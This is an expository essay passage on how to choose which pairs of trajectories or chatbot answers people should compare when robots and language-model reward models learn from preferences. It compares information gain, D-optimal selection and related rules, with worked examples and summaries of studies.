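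## Choosing comparisons when a robot learns a reward function

Choice experiments have a close counterpart in robotics. A person watches two ways a robot could do a task, such as carrying a plate across a kitchen, and picks the better one, much as a respondent chooses between two laptop bags. Each complete movement is called a trajectory, and its reward is a weighted sum of features such as speed and distance from obstacles. The software fits the weights to the person's choices with the logit formula. The fitted reward function guides the robot's later behaviour.

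The mathematics is the same as in a choice experiment. Trajectories are the alternatives, features are the attributes, weights are the part-worths, and the rationality coefficient is the scale. But the robot usually learns from only one person and a few dozen answers, and it picks each question after seeing the previous answer. It keeps a probability distribution over the possible weights, called a belief, and updates it by Bayes' rule. Because the update uses every answer, by the likelihood argument, adaptive questions do not expose it to the winner's curse, provided that the logit model describes the person correctly.

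### Volume removal

In 2017, Sadigh and colleagues proposed a rule for choosing the next pair called volume removal. Every answer makes some weights less plausible, and the rule looks for the pair whose answer should remove the most probability from the belief. It works as follows:

1. Draw many possible sets of weights from the belief.
2. For a candidate pair, use the logit formula to calculate how likely a person with each set of weights is to choose the first trajectory.
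3. Average these probabilities and call the result p̄.
4. Give the pair a score of 2p̄(1−p̄), and show the person the pair with the highest score.

If the person chooses the first trajectory, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each set of weights by the probability of that choice under those weights. This leaves a total probability of p̄, so the update removes 1−p̄. If the person chooses the second, the update removes p̄. Weighting the two amounts by the chance of each answer gives the score, 2p̄(1−p̄).

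For two options, this is exactly half the percentage measure of balance that Rose and Scarpa used, calculated from the average prediction, so it has the same flaw. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, prove that a pair of identical trajectories gets the highest possible score. They argue that the rule works in practice only because the search for the best pair is hard and usually stops at a more useful one. Even so, volume removal often presents very similar trajectories, according to *APReL* (2021), which describes a software library for this kind of learning.

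Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a household robot that could reach for a plate at any speed up to 10 metres per second. A robot using volume removal may ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, which splits the possible speeds in half but is a question nobody can answer reliably. A choice between 2.5 and 7.5 also splits them in half and is usually easier to answer. Suppose the reward falls by 0.04 times the squared distance from the person's ideal speed, and every ideal speed between 0 and 10 is equally plausible. Someone whose ideal is 2 would choose 4.9 over 5.1 only 51% of the time, but 2.5 over 7.5 about 77% of the time. Averaged over all the ideal speeds, each option in either pair is chosen half the time, so volume removal gives both pairs the same score.

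### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues replaced this score with information gain, the expected fall in the learner's uncertainty about the weights. It can be written as a difference between two entropies:

information gain = H(answer) − average over ω of H(answer | ω)

Here ω is a set of weights. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the weights, because the person answers inconsistently. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is in bits, and a 50/50 question has an entropy of one bit.

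Suppose only two reward functions are possible and they are equally likely, one for a person who cares mostly about speed and one for a person who cares mostly about keeping away from obstacles. The table shows the probability that each person chooses the first trajectory in each of four questions.

| Question | Speed lover | Cautious person | Average | Volume removal score | Learner's uncertainty | Person's expected uncertainty | Information gain |
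|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two almost identical routes | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Fast and close, or slow and wide | 90% | 10% | 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Safe and quick, or slow with a collision | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Fast and close, or moderate on both | 90% | 50% | 70% | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |

The learner starts with even odds, and one answer to the second question makes it 90% sure of the right reward function. Its uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, a gain of 0.53 bits. Volume removal gives this question the same score as the first, even though the first is worthless. The third question is easy for everyone but also worthless, because both people would give the same answer.

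The second question is balanced in the learner's belief, since the average prediction is 50/50, but lopsided for whoever answers it. Only the balance in the belief is useful. Toubia and colleagues made the same distinction for polyhedral questions when they separated choice balance from utility balance. The distinction matters a lot in the robot's speed example, where the pair 4.9 and 5.1 has an information gain of about 0.0004 bits and the pair 2.5 and 7.5 has a gain of 0.19 bits, although both are perfectly balanced in the belief.

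### Close questions return as the belief narrows

A robot that chooses questions by information gain eventually has to ask close ones. Suppose earlier answers have narrowed a person's ideal speed to between 4.5 and 5.5. Even when offered 2.5 and 7.5, a person with an ideal speed in that interval would pick the speed nearer their ideal at most 55% of the time, and the question's information gain falls to 0.0024 bits. No pair of speeds within the robot's range is easy for every ideal speed that is still possible.

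For a narrow belief, the gain (in natural units, where one unit is 1.44 bits) is approximately

½ p(1−p) × Var(v)

where v is the difference in reward between the two trajectories and Var(v) is its variance under the belief. This is the Fisher information again, with the attribute differences weighted by how unsure the learner still is about each part-worth. An information-gain rule therefore asks easy questions early, when the possible people disagree strongly, and later behaves like the search for an efficient design, with the same dependence on a constant scale.

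### Tests with simulated and real people

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal in four settings: a simple mathematical system, a simulated car, a simulated machine that tosses objects into baskets, and a robot arm that reaches around obstacles. In each, they simulated 100 people with random weights who answered according to the logit model. Learning the weights was faster with information gain in all four settings. Information gain also led to fewer wrong answers than volume removal, especially early on, as expected from the narrowing argument. But it led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions did, so its questions are easy mostly in comparison with those volume removal selects.

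The main simulations put volume removal at a disadvantage because the software scored a fixed list of 500,000 pairs and chose the best. A search that thorough finds pairs of nearly identical options that a less complete search would miss. Bıyık and colleagues repeated the comparison without the fixed list in three of the settings, and information gain still performed better.

They also tried a third answer, "About Equal", which their model makes more likely when the rewards are close. With the setting they used, a person who sees two identical trajectories says "About Equal" 46% of the time and picks each trajectory 27% of the time. Volume removal gives its top score to questions whose three answers are equally likely, so identical pairs no longer get it. Unlike the opt-outs in environmental surveys, "About Equal" has a clear meaning in the model. Adding it improved learning under both rules,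 but the simulated people always used it as the model assumes.

In the user study, 15 people did the car and tossing-machine tasks and 12 did a task with a real robot arm. For each task, each person answered 15 questions from each rule, in random order, and rated how easy it was to choose on a seven-point scale. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. With these questions, they also said less often that they could not tell the options apart, but this difference was significant only for the car and the tossing machine. Participants preferred the behaviour that the software had learned from information-gain questions. These results support the method, but the study did not measure how fast the software learned from real people, since nobody knew their true weights.

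### When to stop asking

Each question also takes the person time and effort. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for this, in the same units as information, from each question's gain, and stop when even the best question's gain is smaller than its penalty. With a penalty of 0.1 bits, for example, the learner would still ask the last question in the table but not one with a gain of 0.03 bits. In simulations, the rule stopped close to the best point.

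One of their cost formulas depends on the question. It assigns a low cost when the two trajectories differ a lot on one feature and little on the others, a pattern that resembles attribute overlap. They expected people to find such questions easier to interpret, but tested the formula only on simulated people.

They prove that stopping is optimal once no question is worth its cost, assuming that no later question can be worth more than the best current one. This assumption holds for a list of questions fixed in advance, but it can fail when questions depend on earlier answers, because one answer may reveal which question to ask next. The 2019 paper made a related claim, that choosing one question at a time comes provably close to the best sequence, but Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) state in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that information gain has no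 such guarantee. The stopping rule is still a sensible guide, though it would be less reliable if people got faster with practice, because later questions would then cost less.

### What a constant scale leaves out

The "person's uncertainty" in the formula is only the entropy of the logit probabilities. It depends on the difference in reward and on a scale, which the method can estimate separately for each person but which stays the same for every question. Two pairs with the same reward gap therefore get the same uncertainty, even if one pair differs only in speed and the other in speed, height, smoothness and distance from three objects. The earlier evidence on trade-offs and overlap suggests that people would answer the second less consistently.

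Such differences could change which question is best. Suppose again that two reward functions are equally likely, and that they favour opposite trajectories. The reward gap between the trajectories is 2.2 units in a complex question and 1.5 in a simple one.

| | Predicted split | Predicted gain | Actual split | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex question, answered at half the scale | 90/10 | 0.53 bits | 75/25 | 0.19 bits |
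| Simple question, answered at full scale | 82/18 | 0.31 bits | 82/18 | 0.31 bits |

The learner would choose the complex question and get less information. It would also become overconfident, treating one answer as raising the probability to 90% when the answer justifies only 75%. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their approach works only as well as its model of the person.

### Costs for types of question

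Later work mostly kept the logit model and changed what the learner optimises. *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2022) extended information gain to four ways of teaching a robot: demonstrating the task, correcting a movement, choosing between two trajectories and saying whether a single trajectory is good enough. It assigned these costs of 20, 15, 10 and 5, and chose the type with the highest gain divided by the logarithm of its cost. Because of the logarithm, a demonstration needs only 1.9 times as much information as a yes-or-no question to be preferred, although its cost is four times as high.

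Without costs, the algorithm usually began with a demonstration and then switched to comparisons. With costs, it asked more yes-or-no questions. It learned better on average than methods that used one type of question or a fixed order, but the simulated teacher made no errors, and the researchers set the example costs by hand. All comparisons had the same cost, so the method does not distinguish a clear choice from a confusing one.

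Measurements suggest that the effort of giving feedback is hard to guess. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) compared people who answered comparisons with an earlier group who physically guided a robot arm, 12 people in each. Comparisons were far less physically demanding (3.8 against 31.7 on a standard workload questionnaire), but the difference in overall workload, 17.4 against 24.2, was not significant. Richer answers can take more effort than simple ones. In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025), participants who set numerical values with sliders rated their mental effort at 3.75, compared with 2.25 for people ranking options, though they also found the sliders more expressive.

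### Learning only what matters for behaviour

In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues object that information gain gives credit for learning any weight, even though some weights matter only in rare situations and different weights can lead to the same behaviour. For each possible answer to a question, their method updates the belief and draws pairs of reward functions from it. It then picks the question expected to make these pairs agree most closely on a chosen standard, such as how they rank trajectories. Information gain is a special case of this method. The approach resembles C-efficiency, which optimises a survey for estimating willingness to pay instead of all the part-worths.

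In one test, the software learned a reward function from comparisons of a Sawyer robot arm feeding a patient, and that function then had to work for a different arm. The new rule beat information gain on all three standards of agreement. Ellis and colleagues tested it on simulated people whose answers matched their true rewards about 95% of the time, with the same noise in every question. A rule that targets the right weights may still choose confusing questions.

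Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, changed how the software generates the pairs. Their method works in these steps:

1. Draw many sets of weights from the belief and keep a few that differ strongly from each other.
2. For each of these, find the trajectory that would be best if those weights were the true ones.
3. Calculate the information gain for every pair of these trajectories and keep the best pair.
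4. Repeat in other imagined surroundings, for instance with gravel in place of grass, and show the person the most informative pair overall.

Each trajectory in the pair is ideal under one set of reward weights, so a person whose weights are near either set should have a clear favourite. This is a practical way to ask questions whose answers the robot is unsure of without making the choice a close one for the person. In the user study, participants reported lower mental workload than with earlier methods and preferred the new method. However, the software does not consider workload when choosing questions, and the two trajectories may differ on many features at once.

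### Modelling what people attend to

Merker and colleagues come closest to modelling complexity itself. Their formula gives each feature its own scale in each question:

P(first) = exp(Σₗ βₗwₗx₁ₗ) / [exp(Σₗ βₗwₗx₁ₗ) + exp(Σₗ βₗwₗx₂ₗ)]

where wₗ is the weight of feature l and x₁ₗ and x₂ₗ are its values in the two trajectories. If βₗ is zero, the person ignores that feature, so the formula can represent attribute non-attendance. The software does not estimate the β's. Instead, it tells people which features to focus on and assumes that they comply.

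The method begins with demonstrations, which usually show some features better than others. Someone guiding a robot arm that carries coffee may keep the mug upright but pay little attention to how close it comes to a person. The software detects such neglected features, discards what the demonstrations seemed to show about them, and keeps the rest as a prior. When it then chooses pairs by information gain, it picks ones that differ on the neglected features. In simulations, this prior improved the learned reward by 13% after five questions, compared with the standard method. The software can also add a sentence, for example asking the user to focus on the distance to the person.

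In the user study, 12 people each tried all four combinations of prior and explanation. The researchers told participants what the robot should aim for, so that the learned reward could be compared with a known one. After ten questions per task, the prior and the explanation had each improved the learned reward, and their combined effect was larger than the sum of their separate effects. Explanations also made questions easier to answer and lowered workload, while the prior had no effect on workload. But participants did not significantly prefer the versions with explanations, and some wanted to weigh all the features themselves.

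The simulations had not predicted much benefit from explanations. The simulated people weighed every feature correctly without help, so directing their attention could only lose information. Real people did better with explanations, which suggests that they could not weigh everything at once and that the constant-scale model overestimates how much their answers to complex questions reveal. But the study was small, and participants had an assigned goal, which may be harder to keep in mind than their own preferences.

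Directing attention to one feature has the same drawback as a survey that never makes people trade one attribute for another. If someone looks only at the distance to the person, the answers show that more distance is better, but not how much extra distance would justify tilting the mug. The size of the weight on distance then depends on how consistently the software assumes people answer. In the simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped at first and then made the learned reward worse, because the weight on that feature grew while the others shrank. Merker and colleagues suggest directing the person's attention to more features as the learner becomes more certain, but have not tested this.

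Instructions can also make the task harder. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers taught people to judge behaviour by a particular rule and then asked them to apply it in an unfamiliar setting. Participants found one of the two rules tested significantly harder to follow, and the researchers suspect that the mental load kept them from answering as the model assumed. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) instead keeps the person's task the same and changes the model of how people respond. Any method for choosing questions can use the changed model.

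## Choosing comparisons for language-model reward models

Developers of chatbots also learn reward functions from human choices. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. From many such choices, a neural network called a reward model learns to give every answer a score, and the developer trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly. The usual formula for the probability of a choice, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is the Bradley–Terry model, which is the logit model with two alternatives and the score as the utility. Training adjusts the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible.

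Generating a pair of answers costs developers far less than having people judge it. Ten answers to each of 500 prompts give 22,500 possible pairs. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) ran an experiment with a pool of this kind and bought between 125 and 1,000 labels at a time, so they had to choose which pairs to label.

### Network features as attributes

A written answer has no list of attributes, but a reward model converts it into a list of numbers. The model's last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Shen and colleagues treat the numbers as the attributes and the weights as the part-worths. If d is the difference between the two answers' numbers, a label has the same information matrix as a choice in a choice experiment, p(1−p)dd′.

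Their method repeats these steps:

1. Use the current reward model to calculate d and the predicted probability p for every candidate pair.
2. Score each pair by how much it adds to the determinant of the information matrix.
3. Buy labels for the pairs with the highest scores.
4. Retrain the whole network, which also changes the features, and start again.

If I is the information matrix from the pairs already collected, adding one pair multiplies the determinant of I by 1 + p(1−p)d′I⁻¹d, where p is the predicted probability that one answer is preferred and d is the difference between the two answers' feature vectors. The term d′I⁻¹d is large when the answers differ in a way that earlier pairs have rarely covered. A simpler rule, called entropy sampling or uncertainty sampling, ignores this term and picks the pairs whose predicted split is nearest 50/50.

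Suppose a reward model has two features, each with an estimated weight of 1. Earlier labels have provided 10 units of information about the first and 1 unit about the second.

| Pair | Difference in features | Predicted split | Increase in determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost identical answers | 0.1, −0.1 | 50/50 | 0.3% |
| Different answers, equally good | 1, −1 | 50/50 | 28% |
| Differ only on the neglected feature | 0, 2 | 88/12 | 42% |
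| One answer much better on both | 2, 2 | 98/2 | 8% |

The nearest-50/50 rule cannot separate the first two pairs, although one is almost worthless. The determinant rule, called D-optimal selection, picks the third.

### Tests with simulated labels

Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, applied optimal design to lists of answers before any labels were available. The choice probability p depends on the unknown weights, so they left p out and maximised the determinant of the information matrix using feature differences alone. For pairs, this amounts to assuming part-worths of zero, as Street and Burgess do for surveys.

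On 2,000 questions from a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic, their method needed 300 queries to rank answers as well as the closest competing methods did with 1,000. On questions from another dataset, Nectar, it needed 150 queries, while the best competitor needed 500. But a logit-type model fitted to the original data simulated all the annotators' choices in these tests, so the annotators were exactly as consistent as the method assumed. They also used fixed features, with 36 dimensions for the Anthropic data and 100 for Nectar, and left reward models for language models to future work.

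Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on two datasets about helpful and harmless answers, using features from three language models. Reward models learned faster and more steadily from pairs chosen by D-optimal selection than from pairs chosen by the other rules, including the nearest-50/50 rule and the one that uses feature differences alone. D-optimal selection also did better when the researchers collected labels in smaller batches and retrained more often. The labels came from existing reward models, which the researchers treated as the truth, rather than from people.

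### Tests with human and model labels

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that near-ties deserve more labels than D-optimal selection gives them. Their aim is to predict correctly which answer is better in every pair, and the exact size of the gap doesn't matter for that. They look at the range of plausible values for each gap and ask how much it would have to shrink to exclude zero. For example:

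| Pair | Estimated gap | Margin of error | Shrinkage needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | none |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

D-optimal selection would choose the first pair because its gap is the most uncertain, although the better answer is already clear. The nearest-50/50 rule would choose the third pair, and Zhao and Jun's rule would choose the second.

Zhao and Jun tested the rules on Anthropic's recorded human labels, training a single layer of weights on fixed features. D-optimal selection did well early and then stalled. The nearest-50/50 rule started slowly but eventually came close to Zhao and Jun's rule, which was the most accurate. They attribute the stall to D-optimal selection not using the labels it collects, but their formula for it does use them, through the predicted splits, so the explanation is incomplete.

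In a synthetic test, the nearest-50/50 rule did worst. Of the 100 pairs, the 40 hard ones all differed in the same direction, so the rule kept selecting them and provided little information about other directions.

Aiming to get every pair right also requires many more labels for close pairs. Under the logit model, finding the better answer takes about 80 times as many labels when the gap is 0.1 as when it is 1. A chatbot that gives the slightly worse of two nearly equal answers does little harm, so a developer may not want to pay for the extra labels.

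*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test. It drew on 49,635 usable votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. Language models had labelled the same pairs, and the selection rules chose which of these model labels to use in training. Training also included 32 to 512 human labels. The researchers then tested each reward model on human votes it had not seen.

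The study measured accuracy and regret. Accuracy is the share of human choices the reward model predicted. Regret compares the behaviour a chatbot would learn from the reward model with what it would learn from a reference model fitted to separate human votes. The table averages over 17 judges and 15 combinations of label budgets.

| Selection rule | Regret (thousandths) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
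| Starting model, no new labels | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| Nearest 50/50 | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| Du and colleagues' own rule | 1.99 | 58.27% |

Buying labels for the closest pairs left the reward model worse than before, while D-optimal selection halved the regret of random selection. The survey of exact ties suggests a reason. Du and colleagues reduced the human reward to two features, so all the pairs that the model scores as tied differ in the same direction, and their labels give almost no information about the size of the weights. Regret depends on that size. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, which may also be why it hardly differed between the rules. A developer who only needs to rank answers would have gained nothing here by using D-optimal instead of random selection.

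These experiments give fairly good support to one lesson from choice design, that closeness alone is a poor target. They provide less evidence about response efficiency. The human labels in Zhao and Jun's test include any extra noise that close pairs caused, but the annotators had not seen a stream of pairs chosen for being hard, so the labels would not show any fatigue or shortcuts that such a stream causes.

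### How often people agree on close pairs

Annotators contradict themselves more often on close pairs. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, ten people judged the same pairs of answers again three days later and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. When they had first called one answer only "slightly better", they agreed with themselves in 17 of 29 cases, or 58.6%. That leaves 34 agreements in the other 46 comparisons, or 74%. The gap of 15 percentage points has a standard error of about 11, so it could be due to chance.

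As with the laptop bags, the logit model predicts lower agreement on close pairs even at a constant scale. If the two judgments are independent, half the disagreement rate estimates p(1−p), which is 0.21 for the "slightly better" pairs and 0.13 for the others. If the scale is constant, labels on the "slightly better" pairs, though less reliable, carry about 1.6 times as much information for the same difference in features.

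The researchers tested their models only on the "much better" pairs because agreement was low. This is sensible for a test set, because even a perfect model would often disagree with a noisy label. But it doesn't mean developers should discard close pairs when training a reward model.

Researchers can't use agreement rates to tell whether close pairs also lower the scale, because nobody knows the true gap in reward between two texts. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that preference data often have no correct labels, and that the effect of annotation quality on the final model can be hard to measure.

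*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) lets the scale vary with the prompt. Its method trains the chatbot directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model. The choice model divides the gap in reward between two answers by a noise level q that depends on the prompt, so the scale λ is 1/q. Most prompts have only one labelled pair, which is not enough to separate the noise from the gap, so a small network predicts q from the prompt, with q kept between 0.5 and 2. The best version won 68.00% and 65.31% of comparisons with the standard method on two sets of prompts, as judged by a reward model. But this version also accounted for how strongly annotators preferred an answer and corrected for answer length, so the gain cannot be credited to the varying scale alone.

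They warn that q may reflect errors in their own model as well as uncertain annotators. Because q is the same for every pair of answers to a prompt, the model can give a vague prompt a lower scale than a clear one, but it cannot give a close pair a lower scale than an easy pair for the same prompt. For text, the claim that harder pairs lower the scale is therefore still an analogy, though the treatment and health surveys make it plausible.

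### Ties and skipped pairs

Many annotation tasks let people answer "tie", and in theory these answers are useful. In the "About Equal" model from robot learning, with the same setting as before, a person who compares two answers with a gap of 2 picks the better one 73% of the time, the worse one 5% and a tie 22%. If the model is right and the tendency to call ties is known, a comparison that allows ties gives nearly twice as much Fisher information about the gap as a forced choice (0.20 against 0.105). Discarding the ties lowers this to 0.07, because ties help to show that the gap is not larger. When the two answers are equally good, discarding the ties loses no information about the gap.

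The benefit of a tie label depends on how consistently people use it. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), where experts made aesthetic judgments, annotators' tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and those who called more ties agreed less with the group. The researchers suspect that excessive ties hide real differences in quality, but these annotators may instead have had weaker opinions or a stricter standard for declaring a winner. A model with one tie threshold for everyone would count such habits as evidence about the answers.

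There is little direct evidence from reward models. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports that adding ties to the Bradley–Terry model helped, but it had no real human data with ties. The idea that ties carry information has therefore been developed in theory and tried in experiments, but those experiments did not show that real annotators use ties as the model assumes.

Skipping a pair is different from calling a tie. Annotators checking answers in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) could choose "Tie" or "Both bad / cannot judge". A clear "both bad" label would give a developer information that comparisons can't, because comparisons reveal only differences in score. The "none" answer in a choice experiment similarly provides a fixed point against which to measure the options. But combining "both bad" with "cannot judge" mixes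 a low opinion of the answers with an inability to assess them, much as the status quo constant mixes preference with avoidance.

### Comparing answers on one point at a time

Attribute overlap has two possible counterparts in text. A developer could edit one answer so that the pair differs in a single respect, such as whether the answer cites a source. Or annotators could judge ordinary answers on one criterion at a time. The same check of answers used something close to the second method, giving annotators a short criterion for each judgment but telling them to put correctness first. It was an evaluation procedure and did not compare this format with an overall judgment.

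Both versions should make the task easier if the Dutch trial of overlap in health surveys applies to text, though this is an argument by analogy. As with overlap, separate labels for accuracy and tone would not show how much of one people would give up for the other, so the developer would also need some overall judgments.

Shen and colleagues allowed comparisons between answers to different prompts as well as to the same prompt, which gave the algorithm more varied differences to choose from. This improved learning in most cases, and the nearest-50/50 rule gained most. The annotator was a reward model, for which these comparisons were no harder than others. A person would have to read two prompts and decide, for example, whether a good recipe is better than a good explanation of a tax rule. If people answered such questions less consistently, the statistical gain could easily disappear,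 and this experiment could not detect that.

### Where the comparison with surveys breaks down

Unlike a survey designer, who chooses the attributes and sets their levels, a developer can only choose among texts that a language model has written, described by features that change whenever the network is retrained. The information matrix for the last layer assumes that the layers below it are fixed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey with the same main title as the textbook, says that researchers have not fully studied how good such approximations are for deep networks. The features may also miss something that readers notice. If a reward model does not represent sarcasm, a sarcastic answer and a sincere one may have almost identical features, and the selection rule would then not choose them for comparison.

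Reading also takes up more of the effort than it does in a survey about laptop bags. Suppose a pair of long answers yields 0.2 units of information and takes four minutes to judge, while a short pair yields 0.1 units and takes one minute. An hour spent on long pairs yields 3 units, and an hour on short pairs yields 6. The experiments described here counted labels or queries, and by that measure the long pair is better. Dividing each pair's score by its expected reading time would be a simple correction, similar to the costs that robotics researchers assign to different types of question.

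Reward models usually pool labels from many annotators, each of whom may judge only a few pairs. A predicted 50/50 split may therefore reflect strong but opposite tastes, such as some annotators preferring short answers and others long ones, and more labels for that pair will not produce agreement. The 2026 survey describes methods that choose both the comparison and the annotator, which makes sense if some people are better at judging certain topics. But choosing annotators for reliability could exclude people whose tastes differ from the majority's.

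The annotator is often another language model. In *TaP* (2025), three doctoral students and several language models labelled pairs of answers. On 300 of these pairs, the models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, well above the rate for the students. Models don't get tired, and if their consistency reflects a high scale, Hauser and Toubia's result suggests that developers can ask them to compare more evenly matched answers than they would ask people to compare. But models can also agree because they share a bias, and collecting more labels will not remove that bias.

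Choosing pairs actively can make this bias worse. If a judge favours long answers and the better answer is longer in half of all pairs, the judge's errors roughly cancel. But if the selection rule mostly picks pairs in which the better answer is longer, the reward model will learn to reward length as well as quality. Du and colleagues' rule therefore estimates the judge's deviation from human preferences together with the reward, and scores pairs only by the information they give about human preferences after accounting for that deviation. In this example, it would favour pairs in which the longer answer is worse.

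On the Chatbot Arena data, this lowered regret by 19% compared with D-optimal selection. The rule needs pairs that both people and the judge have already labelled. In simulations, it did worse than a version without the adjustment when such pairs were scarce, and clearly better only when they outnumbered the new judge labels by about two to one.
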